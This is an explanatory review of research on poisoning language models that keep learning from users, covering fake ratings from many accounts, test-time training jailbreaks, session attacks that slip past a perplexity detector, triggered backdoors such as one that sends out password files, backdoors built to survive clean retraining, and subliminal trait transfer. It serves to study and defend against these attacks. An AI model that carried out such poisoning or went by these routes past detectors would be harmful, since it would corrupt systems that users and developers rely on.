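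The model's scores on a short general-knowledge test barely changed. With the more powerful attacker, for example, they fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. A release gate, the set of tests a new checkpoint must pass before it serves users, would therefore miss this attack if it measured only general ability.

Honest ratings diluted the poison much less than their number would suggest. In the 2025 version, the model produced the fake news 85% of the time when 1,000 poisoned examples were mixed with 2,000 honest ratings, and 73% of the time when they were mixed with 10,000, although the attacker's share of the data fell from 33% to 9%. The increase over the 34% starting rate shrank by only about a quarter, from 51 percentage points to 39. The same change in the attacker's share would cut the shift in the running average described earlier to a fifth.

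Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while most honest ratings concern other subjects and don't push it back. They conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the total. But the 2026 version describes the 73% result as a ratio of one poisoned example to 100 honest ones, which would mean only 100 poisoned examples. The 2025 figure of 1,000 is safer to rely on.

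### Free answers were harder to change

Users usually ask a chatbot open questions rather than offering it a falsehood to choose, so the 2026 version also tested free answers, which GPT-4o checked for the planted material. Even after training on 5,000 examples, 2,000 of them poisoned, the model answered questions about the invented animal and the fake news as it would have before the attack. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, planted material appeared in 16% of answers. The workshop poster for *LLM Hypnosis* gives lower figures for large amounts of data, 11% for the animal and 8% for the news.

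Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of free answers with only 200 poisoned examples. The model could already write both safe and unsafe versions, so the ratings only had to change which one it tended to write. To teach it about wags, the ratings had to replace an answer it would otherwise have given. Ratings are therefore probably more dangerous when a model chooses between things it already does, such as which product to recommend or whether to include a warning, than when they are used to plant new facts.

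The training method also matters. With DPO, the false answer about the invented animal reached 11% in multiple choice and 5% in free answers. The paper calls this comparable to the KTO results, but the effect is far weaker than the 65% seen with KTO. The paper also doesn't make clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar weakness using DPO and a different attack. With 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. The models' learned preferences carried over only partly to the text they wrote, possibly because DPO rewards raising one answer's probability relative to the other's. For example, if the poisoned answer rises from 1% to 2% while the honest one falls from 90% to 45%, the loss improves as much as if the poisoned answer had risen to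 4% and the honest one had stayed at 90%. Users would still see the poisoned answer only 2% of the time.

These experiments differ greatly from a commercial product. Zephyr is small and old, a script assembled the ratings, and the researchers could not test the filters that companies use. Even the smallest share of poison in the main experiments, 10%, would be very high for a popular service. In Meta's reward-model dataset of a million examples, it would be 100,000 examples. If success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, 1,000 might be enough, but a test with 10,000 honest ratings can't show whether that holds for millions. However, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* cites a proof that an attacker who adds data may need a large poisoned set to mislead this kind of training.

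Attackers benefit from the fact that real users rarely rate answers. According to Han and colleagues, only about 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages received a Love. At that rate, an attacker who left 1,000 Loves would contribute as many as ordinary users leave on a million messages. Meta's reward model barely distinguished true answers from false ones, so it might weaken an attempt to plant facts, but it would offer less protection against an attack on tone. Ratings can change a production model, as in 2025, when they contributed to an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering.

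### When the signal is behaviour

Coding tools learn more from what programmers do than from ratings. Jackson and colleagues track whether an edit by Cursor's agent, Composer, stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. The attack could work in much the same way here. The attacker would request code that the model might write safely or unsafely, keep the unsafe version and complain about the safe one.

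Honest data is much more plentiful here because every user either keeps or undoes an edit, even those who never press a rating button. Each Composer update draws on billions of tokens from user sessions. A single attacker would supply a tiny share of those tokens, except perhaps in sessions that use an obscure programming library.

Filtering is harder, though. A thumbs-up for an obviously false sentence looks odd, but a programmer testing something on a private machine may have a good reason to keep insecure code, so rejecting every example of insecure code would discard honest data too.

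Frequent updates both help and hinder an attacker. Composer trains almost entirely on data from its current checkpoint, so in each round the attacker's data competes only with other users' data from the past few hours. The attacker can also try the new checkpoint the same day and adjust the attack. But later rounds may undo the damage if enough honest users work on the same kind of code.

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours to judge a complete result, which would make feedback rarer and clearer. If each judgement counts for more in training, an attacker would need to submit fewer judgements. *LLM Hypnosis* tested only explicit ratings, so the size of the effect with behavioural signals is still unknown.

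### One attacker with many accounts

Companies can limit how much one account influences an update, but an attacker can open more accounts. The University of Cambridge reported in 2025 that verifying a fake account by text message cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. In Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo identification, it cost $4.93. Verifying 1,000 accounts would therefore cost $260 in the United States and $4,930 in Japan. If each account left one poisoned rating, the total would match the 1,000 examples in the fake-news experiment, and no account would look unusually active.

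Large networks of fake accounts already target AI companies, though the known cases involve copying models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data for their own models from more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed these exchanges with unrelated customer requests and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. The Indian news site ThePrint reports that in a later case, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 accounts.

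Shared payment methods, coordinated timing and huge numbers of similar prompts helped expose the earlier campaigns. A poisoning attack with 1,000 ratings would be 16,000 times smaller than those campaigns, too small to detect by volume. It might still be detectable from its content, because the ratings would all have to concern the same narrow subject and the prompts would have an unusual form.

Public leaderboards give some idea of how few false votes can matter. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated an attack using about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models, and found that a few hundred new votes could improve a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that raising a model near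 the bottom by four places would take 381 votes, while raising the fifth-place model by four places would take 3,127. Models near the bottom are easier to move because they usually have fewer votes, and obscure subjects should be easier to poison for a similar reason. But changing a ranking is easier than changing a model's answers, because every vote feeds directly into the score.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests some warning signs, such as a sudden 400% rise in five-star ratings for a single tool, all from one region, or feedback that arrives at fixed intervals, which usually means a script is sending it. Checking for these signs would catch a careless attacker, but someone who spread the ratings over several weeks and countries could avoid both.

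Removing fake feedback may also leave very little real feedback. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a blockchain-based system in which reviewers rate AI agents, and used shared sources of funding to identify coordinated groups of reviewers. When the researchers removed those groups' ratings, many agents had no valid ratings left. A marketplace without valid ratings can't tell its customers which agents to trust. A developer training a model can at least leave out of the update any subject that has too little real feedback, but an attacker could then use fake ratings to stop the model from learning about that subject.

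## Data poisoning through the text of a conversation

An attacker who uses ratings has to get the model to write a falsehood before rewarding it. Test-time training removes that step, because the model trains directly on the attacker's message.

Three studies from 2026 examined whether users could exploit this to jailbreak a model, that is, to get it to fulfil a harmful request it was trained to refuse. The researchers mostly built the updating systems themselves, using open models.

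### How a message becomes training data

A user's message arrives without a correct answer attached, so the model has no answer to learn from. It can still practise predicting the message. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, developed a method that takes gradient steps to lower the message's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

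perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)))

T is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave each token after seeing the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. More predictable text has lower perplexity.

Practising on questions can improve answers because both depend on many of the same weights. After a small gradient step on a question x, with learning rate η, the log-probability of an answer y changes by approximately

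η × ∇log p(x) · ∇log p(y | x)

Each ∇ term lists how fast a log-probability would rise as each weight increases. The product of the two lists is positive when weight changes that make the question more predictable also make the answer more predictable. Hu and colleagues measured this product on 400 batches of questions with their correct answers and found it was zero or higher in 98.75% of the batches.

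The method changes only a LoRA adapter. It skips messages with a perplexity below about 20, because the model would learn little from them, and gives the least predictable messages the most influence. On medical questions, it raised the score of Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, from 0.127 to 0.237 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. When the model answered questions as they arrived and updated once every 100 questions, the score reached only 0.134.

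Other methods use the message less directly. In *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), the system builds a small training set from the user's question, trains an adapter on it and then answers the original question.

### Resetting the weights or keeping them

Test-time training systems commonly discard the updated weights after each answer, so an attacker has to supply all the harmful training text with the request it is meant to affect, and do so again for the next request.

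A service could instead keep the adapter until the session ends, so that it gradually adjusts to the user's subject. Each message then affects every later answer in the session. An attacker can spread the training over many messages, and the attack can work even if the model never trains on the final harmful request.

Neither design changes the model for other users, as long as the service actually discards the adapter. But in both designs, the attacker's data isn't diluted by benign data.

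### Attacks when the weights reset after each answer

In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested seven open models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. They generated ten answers to each of 50 harmful requests. Success at 10 means that at least one of the ten answers was harmful.

They considered three threat models, which are assumptions about what the attacker controls:

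- **Self-supervised:** the model trains only on the request it is about to answer.
- **Few-shot:** the attacker also supplies training examples. The researchers used five other harmful requests, each paired with the opening words of an answer that agrees to help.
- **Generation-phase:** the attacker supplies the opening words of an agreeable answer to the request itself, and the model trains on those.

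| Training with a LoRA adapter | Average success at 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Request alone (self-supervised) | 17% |
| Five examples (few-shot) | 95% |
| Start of the answer (generation-phase) | 93% |

These averages use the number of gradient steps (one, two, five or ten) that worked best for each model. With five steps for every model, the few-shot attack still averages 95% and the generation-phase attack 89%, but with one step they average 43% and 54%. Training on the request alone averages 13% with one step and 7% with five. An attacker who can't control the number of steps should therefore expect lower rates than those in the table.

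Training on the bare request had little effect on the largest models. Llama3 70B's rate rose from 4% to at most 8%, and Qwen3 32B's never exceeded its starting rate of 2%. The researchers adapted the training settings from smaller models, so better settings might have had more effect. Size gave much less protection against the stronger attacks, which reached at least 92% on Llama3 70B and 78% on Qwen3 32B.

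The weight changes caused most of this effect. When Antonelli and colleagues put the same five examples into the conversation without any training, average success at 10 was 10.9%. After five gradient steps on those examples, it was 94.9%. None of the examples contained a complete harmful answer, and in most set-ups a single example substantially weakened the model's refusals.

Models trained on examples from one category, such as cybercrime, also usually answered harmful requests from other categories. The rate exceeded 85% at 10 for almost every pairing of categories. The models apparently learned from the examples to agree in general.

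The researchers also attacked models through Tinker, a commercial service that lets customers train models on their own data. The few-shot attack cost less than $2 and reached 100% at 10 on GPT-OSS 120B, which has about 120 billion weights. Training on the bare request had no effect on either model tested on Tinker. An ordinary chat service would be exposed to the stronger attacks only if it trained on user-supplied examples or answers.

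### Garbled answers that judges count as harmful

Repeated training on one short text can damage a model's writing. Some models in these experiments repeated the opening phrase endlessly, echoed the request or produced gibberish. These answers contain no harmful information, but they often start by agreeing to help, so an automated judge may classify them as harmful.

Antonelli and colleagues added 50 garbled answers to a set of 300 answers that people had labelled. Their judge, Llama3 70B, wrongly classified all 50 as harmful, which lowered its accuracy from 91% to 78%. The size of the drop depends partly on the share of garbled answers, which was one in seven, so an experiment with a smaller share would need a smaller correction.

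A set of rules that checked for repetition, echoed requests and similar faults caught 45 of these 50 answers. A second language model, which judged only whether an answer was coherent and had real content, caught all 50. At first it also rejected some genuine answers because the test set cut them off after 150 tokens. Telling the model to ignore the cut-off fixed this and brought overall accuracy to 92.3%.

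The success rates above count only answers that passed the coherence check and that the judge classified as harmful. Without the coherence check, researchers could mistake a model that produces incoherent text for a dangerous one.

### Training on a majority vote

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on questions without an answer key. The model answers each question many times, the system treats the most common answer as correct, and training rewards the answers that match it. This can work well in mathematics, where a model that is often right can learn to be right more consistently.

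When requests are harmful, the vote can reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. Suppose the model complies 60% of the time and refuses otherwise. If the vote counts each answer only as compliance or refusal, compliance wins a vote among 64 answers about 93% of the time. Training then rewards compliance and makes it more common. If the model instead refuses 60% of the time, the same process makes refusal more common.

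In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. They trained the models on competition mathematics problems mixed with jailbreak prompts, which made up about 37% of the mixture. They then measured attack success on jailbreak prompts the models had not trained on.

The models became safer in 13 of 15 combinations of model and prompt set. For example, the attack success rate of one small Qwen model fell from 41% to 3%. Harmfulness increased in only one combination, where a Qwen model's rate rose from 82% to 94%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rate fell slightly, from 90% to 88%, so models that started out harmful did not always become more so.

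Khattar and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how the system counted votes, which was by comparing only the last token of each answer. Refusals tend to end in similar words, so they formed large majorities, while harmful answers ended in many different ways and split the vote.

The increase in refusals came with weaker reasoning. A Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 31.5% on the mathematics problems after training without jailbreak prompts, but only 18% to 22% when the training mixture included them. Some models began to reuse stock phrases regardless of the problem.

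All five models also became more willing to answer harmful requests when the researchers replaced the jailbreak prompts with 50 ordinary, harmless instructions. The 3-billion-weight Llama model's attack success rate rose from 4% to 20%. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals outside test-time training.

A deliberate attack put a harmful request and a mathematics problem in the same message, so that rewarding the model for solving the problem also rewarded it for answering the request. On the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the attack's success rate rose from about 1% to 45%, and mathematics accuracy fell to 3.3%. But every training message had this form, which would be unlikely in a service with many users. When the researchers used a different set of harmful requests, the same model became more harmful for about 100 steps and then returned to its starting level.

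They also tried a simple filter that gave no reward unless the winning answer was a number. It prevented changes from ordinary jailbreak prompts in the reported test, but it failed against the combined messages because those answers still ended in a number.

### Attacks when updates last for a session

*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with less control than in the few-shot and generation-phase attacks. The attacker could only send messages. The service never trained on the model's answers, but it kept each update until the end of the session.

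Their service used a version of the perplexity method from Hu and colleagues. It first answered each message, then calculated a score, s, equal to the logarithm of the message's perplexity. The score determined how heavily the message would count in training:

w = λ × exp(s − τ) if s > τ, and w = 0 otherwise

The researchers set λ to 0.1. The threshold τ determines which messages the service skips, and it was 0 in the main experiments, so almost any message could change the weights. The service then updated only a LoRA adapter, taking one gradient step on w × L, where L is the model's average loss when predicting the user's words.

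Raising τ to 3, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, hardly helped. It excluded at most 2% of the attack messages for any model, and success rates changed by no more than 4 percentage points. Skipping predictable messages saves computation but doesn't identify malicious ones.

For each of 100 harmful behaviours, another language model wrote a sequence of 12 messages in advance. Each sequence started harmlessly and approached the harmful request in small steps. The service trained its model on the first 11 messages, then used the model with the accumulated weight changes to answer the last one.

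Gradual escalation can jailbreak a model even when its weights are fixed, so Feng and colleagues ran every sequence twice, once with updates and once without, to isolate the effect of updating. The messages and settings were identical in both runs, but the model's answers could differ.

| Model | One try, fixed weights | One try, with updates | At 10, fixed weights | At 10, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
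| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |
| Average | 34% | 47% | 44% | 66% |

Updating raised the average attack success rate by 13 percentage points with one try and 22.25 points with 10. With only 100 behaviours, chance could explain part of a ten-point gain on one model, but success rose on all four models by both measures. The automated judge agreed with people on 96% of 200 answers. In all eight disagreements it labelled a harmless answer harmful, so the absolute rates may be slightly too high.

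For the two Qwen models, the conversation alone accounted for most of the successes. Updating the weights made a larger relative difference for Llama and Gemma, more than doubling their success rates at 10.

Even so, a different multi-message attack, which keeps harmful content out of every message before the last, was more effective against Gemma. It succeeded 64% of the time at 10 with fixed weights, compared with 43% for the new attack with updates. Weight updates add another way to attack a model that may already be vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks.

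### The training text caused most of the increase

Training on any text might have weakened the model's refusals. To check this, Feng and colleagues kept the attack conversations the same but trained the adapter on different text after each answer.

| Text used for training | Average success at 10 across the four models |
|---|---|
| None (fixed weights) | 43.8% |
| The attack messages | 66.0% |
| Harmless questions on the same topic | 43.5% |
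| Harmful questions on another topic | 48.3% |
| Harmless, unrelated instructions | 43.5% |

All three replacements removed most of the increase, although individual models still differed from the fixed-weight result by up to 11 points. The attack needed training text that was both harmful and about the subject of the final request.

The order of the messages mattered less. Shuffling the first 11 weakened the attack with or without updates, but updating still added 16 to 26 points at 10. When every message was the final request, with no buildup, updating added at most 2 points on three models but raised Llama from 4% to 26%.

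### Why the effect stayed with one request and one session

The poisoned adapters did not make the model generally willing to help with harmful requests. The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B by giving it only the final request, without the earlier conversation. The original model complied 1% of the time, compared with 8% with an adapter from an attack on that same request and an average of 2.1% with adapters from attacks on the other behaviours.

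The formula for the change in an answer's probability helps explain this. A training step makes an answer more likely if it moves the weights in a direction that also favours that answer. Messages about one harmful subject share much of their vocabulary and content with a detailed answer on that subject, but little with answers on other subjects.

The training data probably also explains why the few-shot attack in Antonelli and colleagues' study spread so much further. Its examples included the start of an answer agreeing to help, and such openings are much the same on any subject. Feng and colleagues trained only on the user's messages, so their model was never trained to agree.

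The effect stayed within one session because the service discarded the adapter when it ended. The researchers did not test a service that saved the adapter for later sessions or merged it into a shared model.

Resetting the weights partway through a session would not fully undo the attack either, because updating also changes the answers that stay in the conversation. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers combined the original or changed weights with the conversation from either kind of session:

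| Conversation | Weights for the final answer | One try | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the fixed-weight session | Original | 59% | 67% |
| From the fixed-weight session | Changed | 66% | 71% |
| From the updating session | Original | 60% | 80% |
| From the updating session | Changed | 73% | 85% |

Restoring the original weights removed nearly all the added risk on a single try. With 10 tries, the attack success rate was still 80%, compared with 67% in a session that had never updated. A service that restores the weights after detecting an attack should therefore also clear the conversation.

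### A perplexity detector that missed the attack

A service can look for poisoning by testing the changed weights, without reading the user's messages. Antonelli and colleagues designed a detector for this, based on 100 harmful questions, each paired with the start of a harmful answer. The detector measures how much the perplexity of each answer falls after training. A fall means that the model has become more likely to write that harmful answer. It then calculates

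d = average fall in perplexity / standard deviation of the falls

The standard deviation measures how much the falls vary across questions. A high d means harmful answers became more likely fairly consistently, and the detector raises an alarm if d passes a threshold set for that model.

In its original test, the detector caught every few-shot attack on four models and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless requests. The researchers warned that an attacker who learned or guessed the reference questions could probably avoid detection.

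The session attack evaded the detector even though it wasn't designed to. Feng and colleagues compared the weights at the start and end of each session, using the published threshold of 0.77 for Qwen3-8B. The detector flagged none of the 100 attack sessions, including the 73 that succeeded on one try. When they lowered the threshold to 0.736, based on half of the sessions, the detector still caught none of the attacks in the other half.

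The detector tests for a broad change, while this attack mainly affects one request. For example, suppose the perplexity of one reference answer falls by 50 and the other 99 stay the same. The average fall is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 5, so d is only 0.1. If the fall were ten times larger, d would still be 0.1, because the average and the standard deviation would both grow tenfold. The detector could therefore miss an attack even if the targeted request was among its reference questions, as it was here.

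The researchers also tried checking the weights after every message and judging each session by its highest score. At the published threshold, this flagged 80% of attack sessions but also 81% of 400 harmless ones, because checking 11 times gave harmless sessions more chances to set off an alarm. A threshold chosen to allow false alarms in up to 10% of harmless sessions caught only 6 of 50 attacks in the half of the data reserved for testing.

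### Message screening caught every attack

Screening the text of the messages worked much better. Feng and colleagues checked each message separately with Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and ended the session at the first message it labelled unsafe. This stopped all 100 attack sequences before the final request, on average at about the seventh message.

Neither the main results nor the appendix reports how often the screener would stop harmless conversations. A screener that flagged every message would also have caught all 100 attacks. The study included 400 harmless sessions made from real users' messages, but used them only to test the perplexity detector.

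The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows that accuracy depends heavily on the kind of message. It measures accuracy with F1 scores, which fall when a screener misses harmful messages or flags harmless ones. When only the unsafe label counted, as in Feng and colleagues' work, the same 8-billion-weight version scored 98.5 out of 100 on HarmBench, a set of clearly harmful requests, but 82.8 on ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages.

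Even a screener with a low error rate can interrupt many long sessions. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless messages, and its errors were independent, it would interrupt 1 − 0.95^11, or about 43%, of harmless sessions within 11 messages. A service could instead answer a flagged message normally but not train on it, so that a false alarm would block one update rather than end the conversation.

The attack sequences were not designed to evade the screener, so a more careful attacker might do better. But hiding the harmful content may make the training less effective. Feng and colleagues repeated their comparison with two existing attacks that avoid openly harmful messages until the end. Updating changed one attack's success rate by at most 2.5 points on any model. For the other attack, the change at 10 ranged from a 16-point fall to a 4-point rise.

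## Backdoors and poisoned data that pass inspection

Message screening caught the session attacks because their text was openly harmful. Backdoors are harder to find. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, a name or a comment in a code file.

### How a model learns a backdoor

An attacker plants a backdoor by supplying training examples in which the trigger and the unwanted behaviour occur together. A model with only two weights, u and v, shows how ordinary training does the rest. Let its tendency to misbehave be

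s = u + v × t

where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. Each poisoned example has t = 1, so it raises both u and v. Each honest example has t = 0, so it lowers u and leaves v alone. With enough of both, u ends up very low and v very high, and the model misbehaves only when it sees the trigger.

Honest users can't outweigh the attacker in a backdoor attack because they never type the trigger. In the running average described earlier, the attacker's share of the data, p, limited the damage. But the attacker supplies every example that contains the trigger, so p is 100% among those examples.

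Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because their questions don't contain the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained a Llama model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The model then fulfilled 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger. It refused every harmful request with no added phrase, and 93% of those with a phrase that looked similar to the trigger. In another model, a backdoor changed the scores on eight standard benchmarks by at most one percentage point. Testers can't realistically guess the trigger, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases.

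Frequent updates give an attacker repeated chances. If a company trains a model only once, poisoned data that arrives too late or has no effect is wasted. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, an attacker would get about 100 attempts in three weeks and could check each one by typing the trigger. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a filter that catches one will probably catch similar ones, so the true chance may be lower.

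### Whether the number or the share matters

In the ratings experiments, the number of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than their share of the data, but those tests used at most 10,000 honest ratings.

Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. Into each dataset they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They trained every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

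The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough for a successful attack at any size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked about equally well on both, so its success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the dataset.

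The team also tested fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset and is closer to what happens in an update. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make this work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. For the Llama model and harmful requests, they fitted a formula to their results:

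success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives k ≈ 30 when n is 1,000 and k ≈ 34 when n is 100,000, so a hundred times as much data requires only about four more poisoned examples. The formula is a rough summary, and the researchers warn that small changes to the data could alter it.

The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. In the German test with 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. A developer can therefore make this attack harder by taking smaller steps in each update, but the model will learn more slowly.

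These results don't show that 250 malicious chats could plant a backdoor in a commercial chatbot. The researchers wrote each poisoned example in full, including the answer, whereas someone who can only rate answers has to get the model to write the bad ones. The proportion of poisoned data may also matter more when the data consists of ratings. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a general-purpose backdoor. Gibberish is also a fairly easy behaviour to plant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

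Anthropic argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting any text into the pretraining dataset, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer. A product that trains on its users' activity removes much of this obstacle, so its updates are more exposed than pretraining in this respect.

### One poisoned task in a sequence

Poisoned data can also damage a model without a trigger, and the damage spreads further when the model learns in stages. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers that learned in a series of tasks, each covering a few new classes of image, and kept no images from earlier tasks. The attacker controlled the data for one task but had no access to the model and knew nothing about the other tasks.

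The attack used standard image distortions, such as blur, and left every label correct. In its most effective form, it distorted every picture in half of the classes. The classifier could then use the distortion to tell those classes from the others, so it learned less about what the pictures showed.

The table gives the final accuracy on a set of ten classes. The sequential classifier learned two classes at a time, and the attacker poisoned the third of its five tasks.

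| Training | Earlier classes | Poisoned task's classes | Later classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes at once, clean | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% |
| All classes at once, poisoned | 93.8% | 46.2% | 92.7% |
| One task after another, clean | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% |
| One task after another, poisoned | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% |

The damage stayed within the poisoned classes when the classifier learned everything at once, but when it learned in sequence, accuracy fell by 18.5 points on classes it had already learned and by 13.7 points on classes it learned afterwards. The sequential classifier had no clean pictures of the old classes to counteract the bad task. With another training method, which was much less accurate to begin with, overall accuracy fell by only 3.4 points.

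The attacker had to poison nearly all the pictures in the chosen classes, because distorting 80% of them did much less damage than distorting them all. Poisoning that large a share would be easier in an adapter trained on one customer's data than in a shared model. Classifiers that kept some old pictures resisted the attack better.

Testing on held-out pictures from the same task did not reveal the problem because the attacker had distorted those too. The classifier scored reasonably well on them and much worse on clean pictures. A release gate that draws its test questions from recent user data has the same weakness.

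Pawlak and colleagues proposed saving a checkpoint before each task, checking the classifier for signs of poisoning afterwards, and rolling back if any appeared. The check compares the network's internal responses before and after training, layer by layer, and flags changes larger than those an early, clean task produced. It caught 80% of attacks that distorted every class and 60% of those that distorted half the classes.

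Its overall accuracy was 92.3% and 86.2% respectively, but 92% of the tasks were clean, so a check that never flagged anything would have scored about 92%. The figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of clean tasks in the first case and 12% in the second. In 100 updates with the same mix, the check would catch about five of the eight half-distorted ones and reject about 11 clean ones. Rollback limits the damage from a detected attack, but using it with a check this imprecise would also discard a lot of legitimate learning.

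### Whether a backdoor survives later updates

Later training on clean data usually weakens a backdoor, just as it overwrites other things a model has learned. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, later training on about 100,000 clean examples cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. Training directly against the backdoor took far less data, but required knowing which behaviour to correct. They countered the backdoor that switched GPT-3.5 Turbo to German by training the model to answer German questions in English, and 100 examples cut the success rate to below 30%.

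The decline is often incomplete. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made three coding models try to send out a file of passwords and keys. They then trained the models on clean coding work, first by having them imitate successful examples and then by reinforcement learning, the method behind the frequent updates to coding tools.

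| Model size (weights) | Before clean training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Imitation removed most of the effect, but reinforcement learning hardly changed what was left. This is plausible because clean coding tasks don't contain the trigger, so no reward depends on how the model responds to it. A product that updates only by reinforcement learning might therefore keep a backdoor for a long time. But the study covered a single sequence of training, with only 100 test cases per condition, so it can't show what hundreds of small updates would do.

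A low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can try repeatedly. In a harder test, where the trigger appeared near the start of the task, it worked on the 7-billion-weight model in only 2 of 100 cases. At that rate, an attacker who made 35 independent attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

Attackers can also design backdoors to survive clean training. When Zhan and colleagues strengthened their backdoor before clean training, its success rate on the 7-billion-weight model was 76% afterward, compared with 20% without the strengthening. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), Cui, Han and colleagues found that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effect over several rounds of clean training, while one designed to persist kept more than 99%. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*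 (2024) reported the same contrast.

In both language-model studies, the attacker controlled the original model before its new owner trained it, which is more power than a user has. This is still a realistic route into a product. Zhan and colleagues note that Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on another company's model, Kimi K2.5. There is no sign that Kimi contains a backdoor, but a developer in that position can't count on its own updates to remove one. The attacker in these experiments also didn't add more poison later, whereas someone with an account on a product that keeps learning could do so whenever the effect began to fade.

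### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Reading the training data would expose an example that pairs a strange phrase with a harmful answer. It may not expose a trait that passes through data unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
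2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. To imitate those choices, the student adjusts weights that also affect what it writes about animals. The effect usually requires the teacher and student to have a common origin, because a model with different weights would not have the same link between numbers and cats. A product that trains on its own model's answers meets this condition automatically, as does a model that writes its own training data.

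The effect is real but unreliable. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 0.9% when it was different. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the original method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for the more complex belief that AI is superior to humans.

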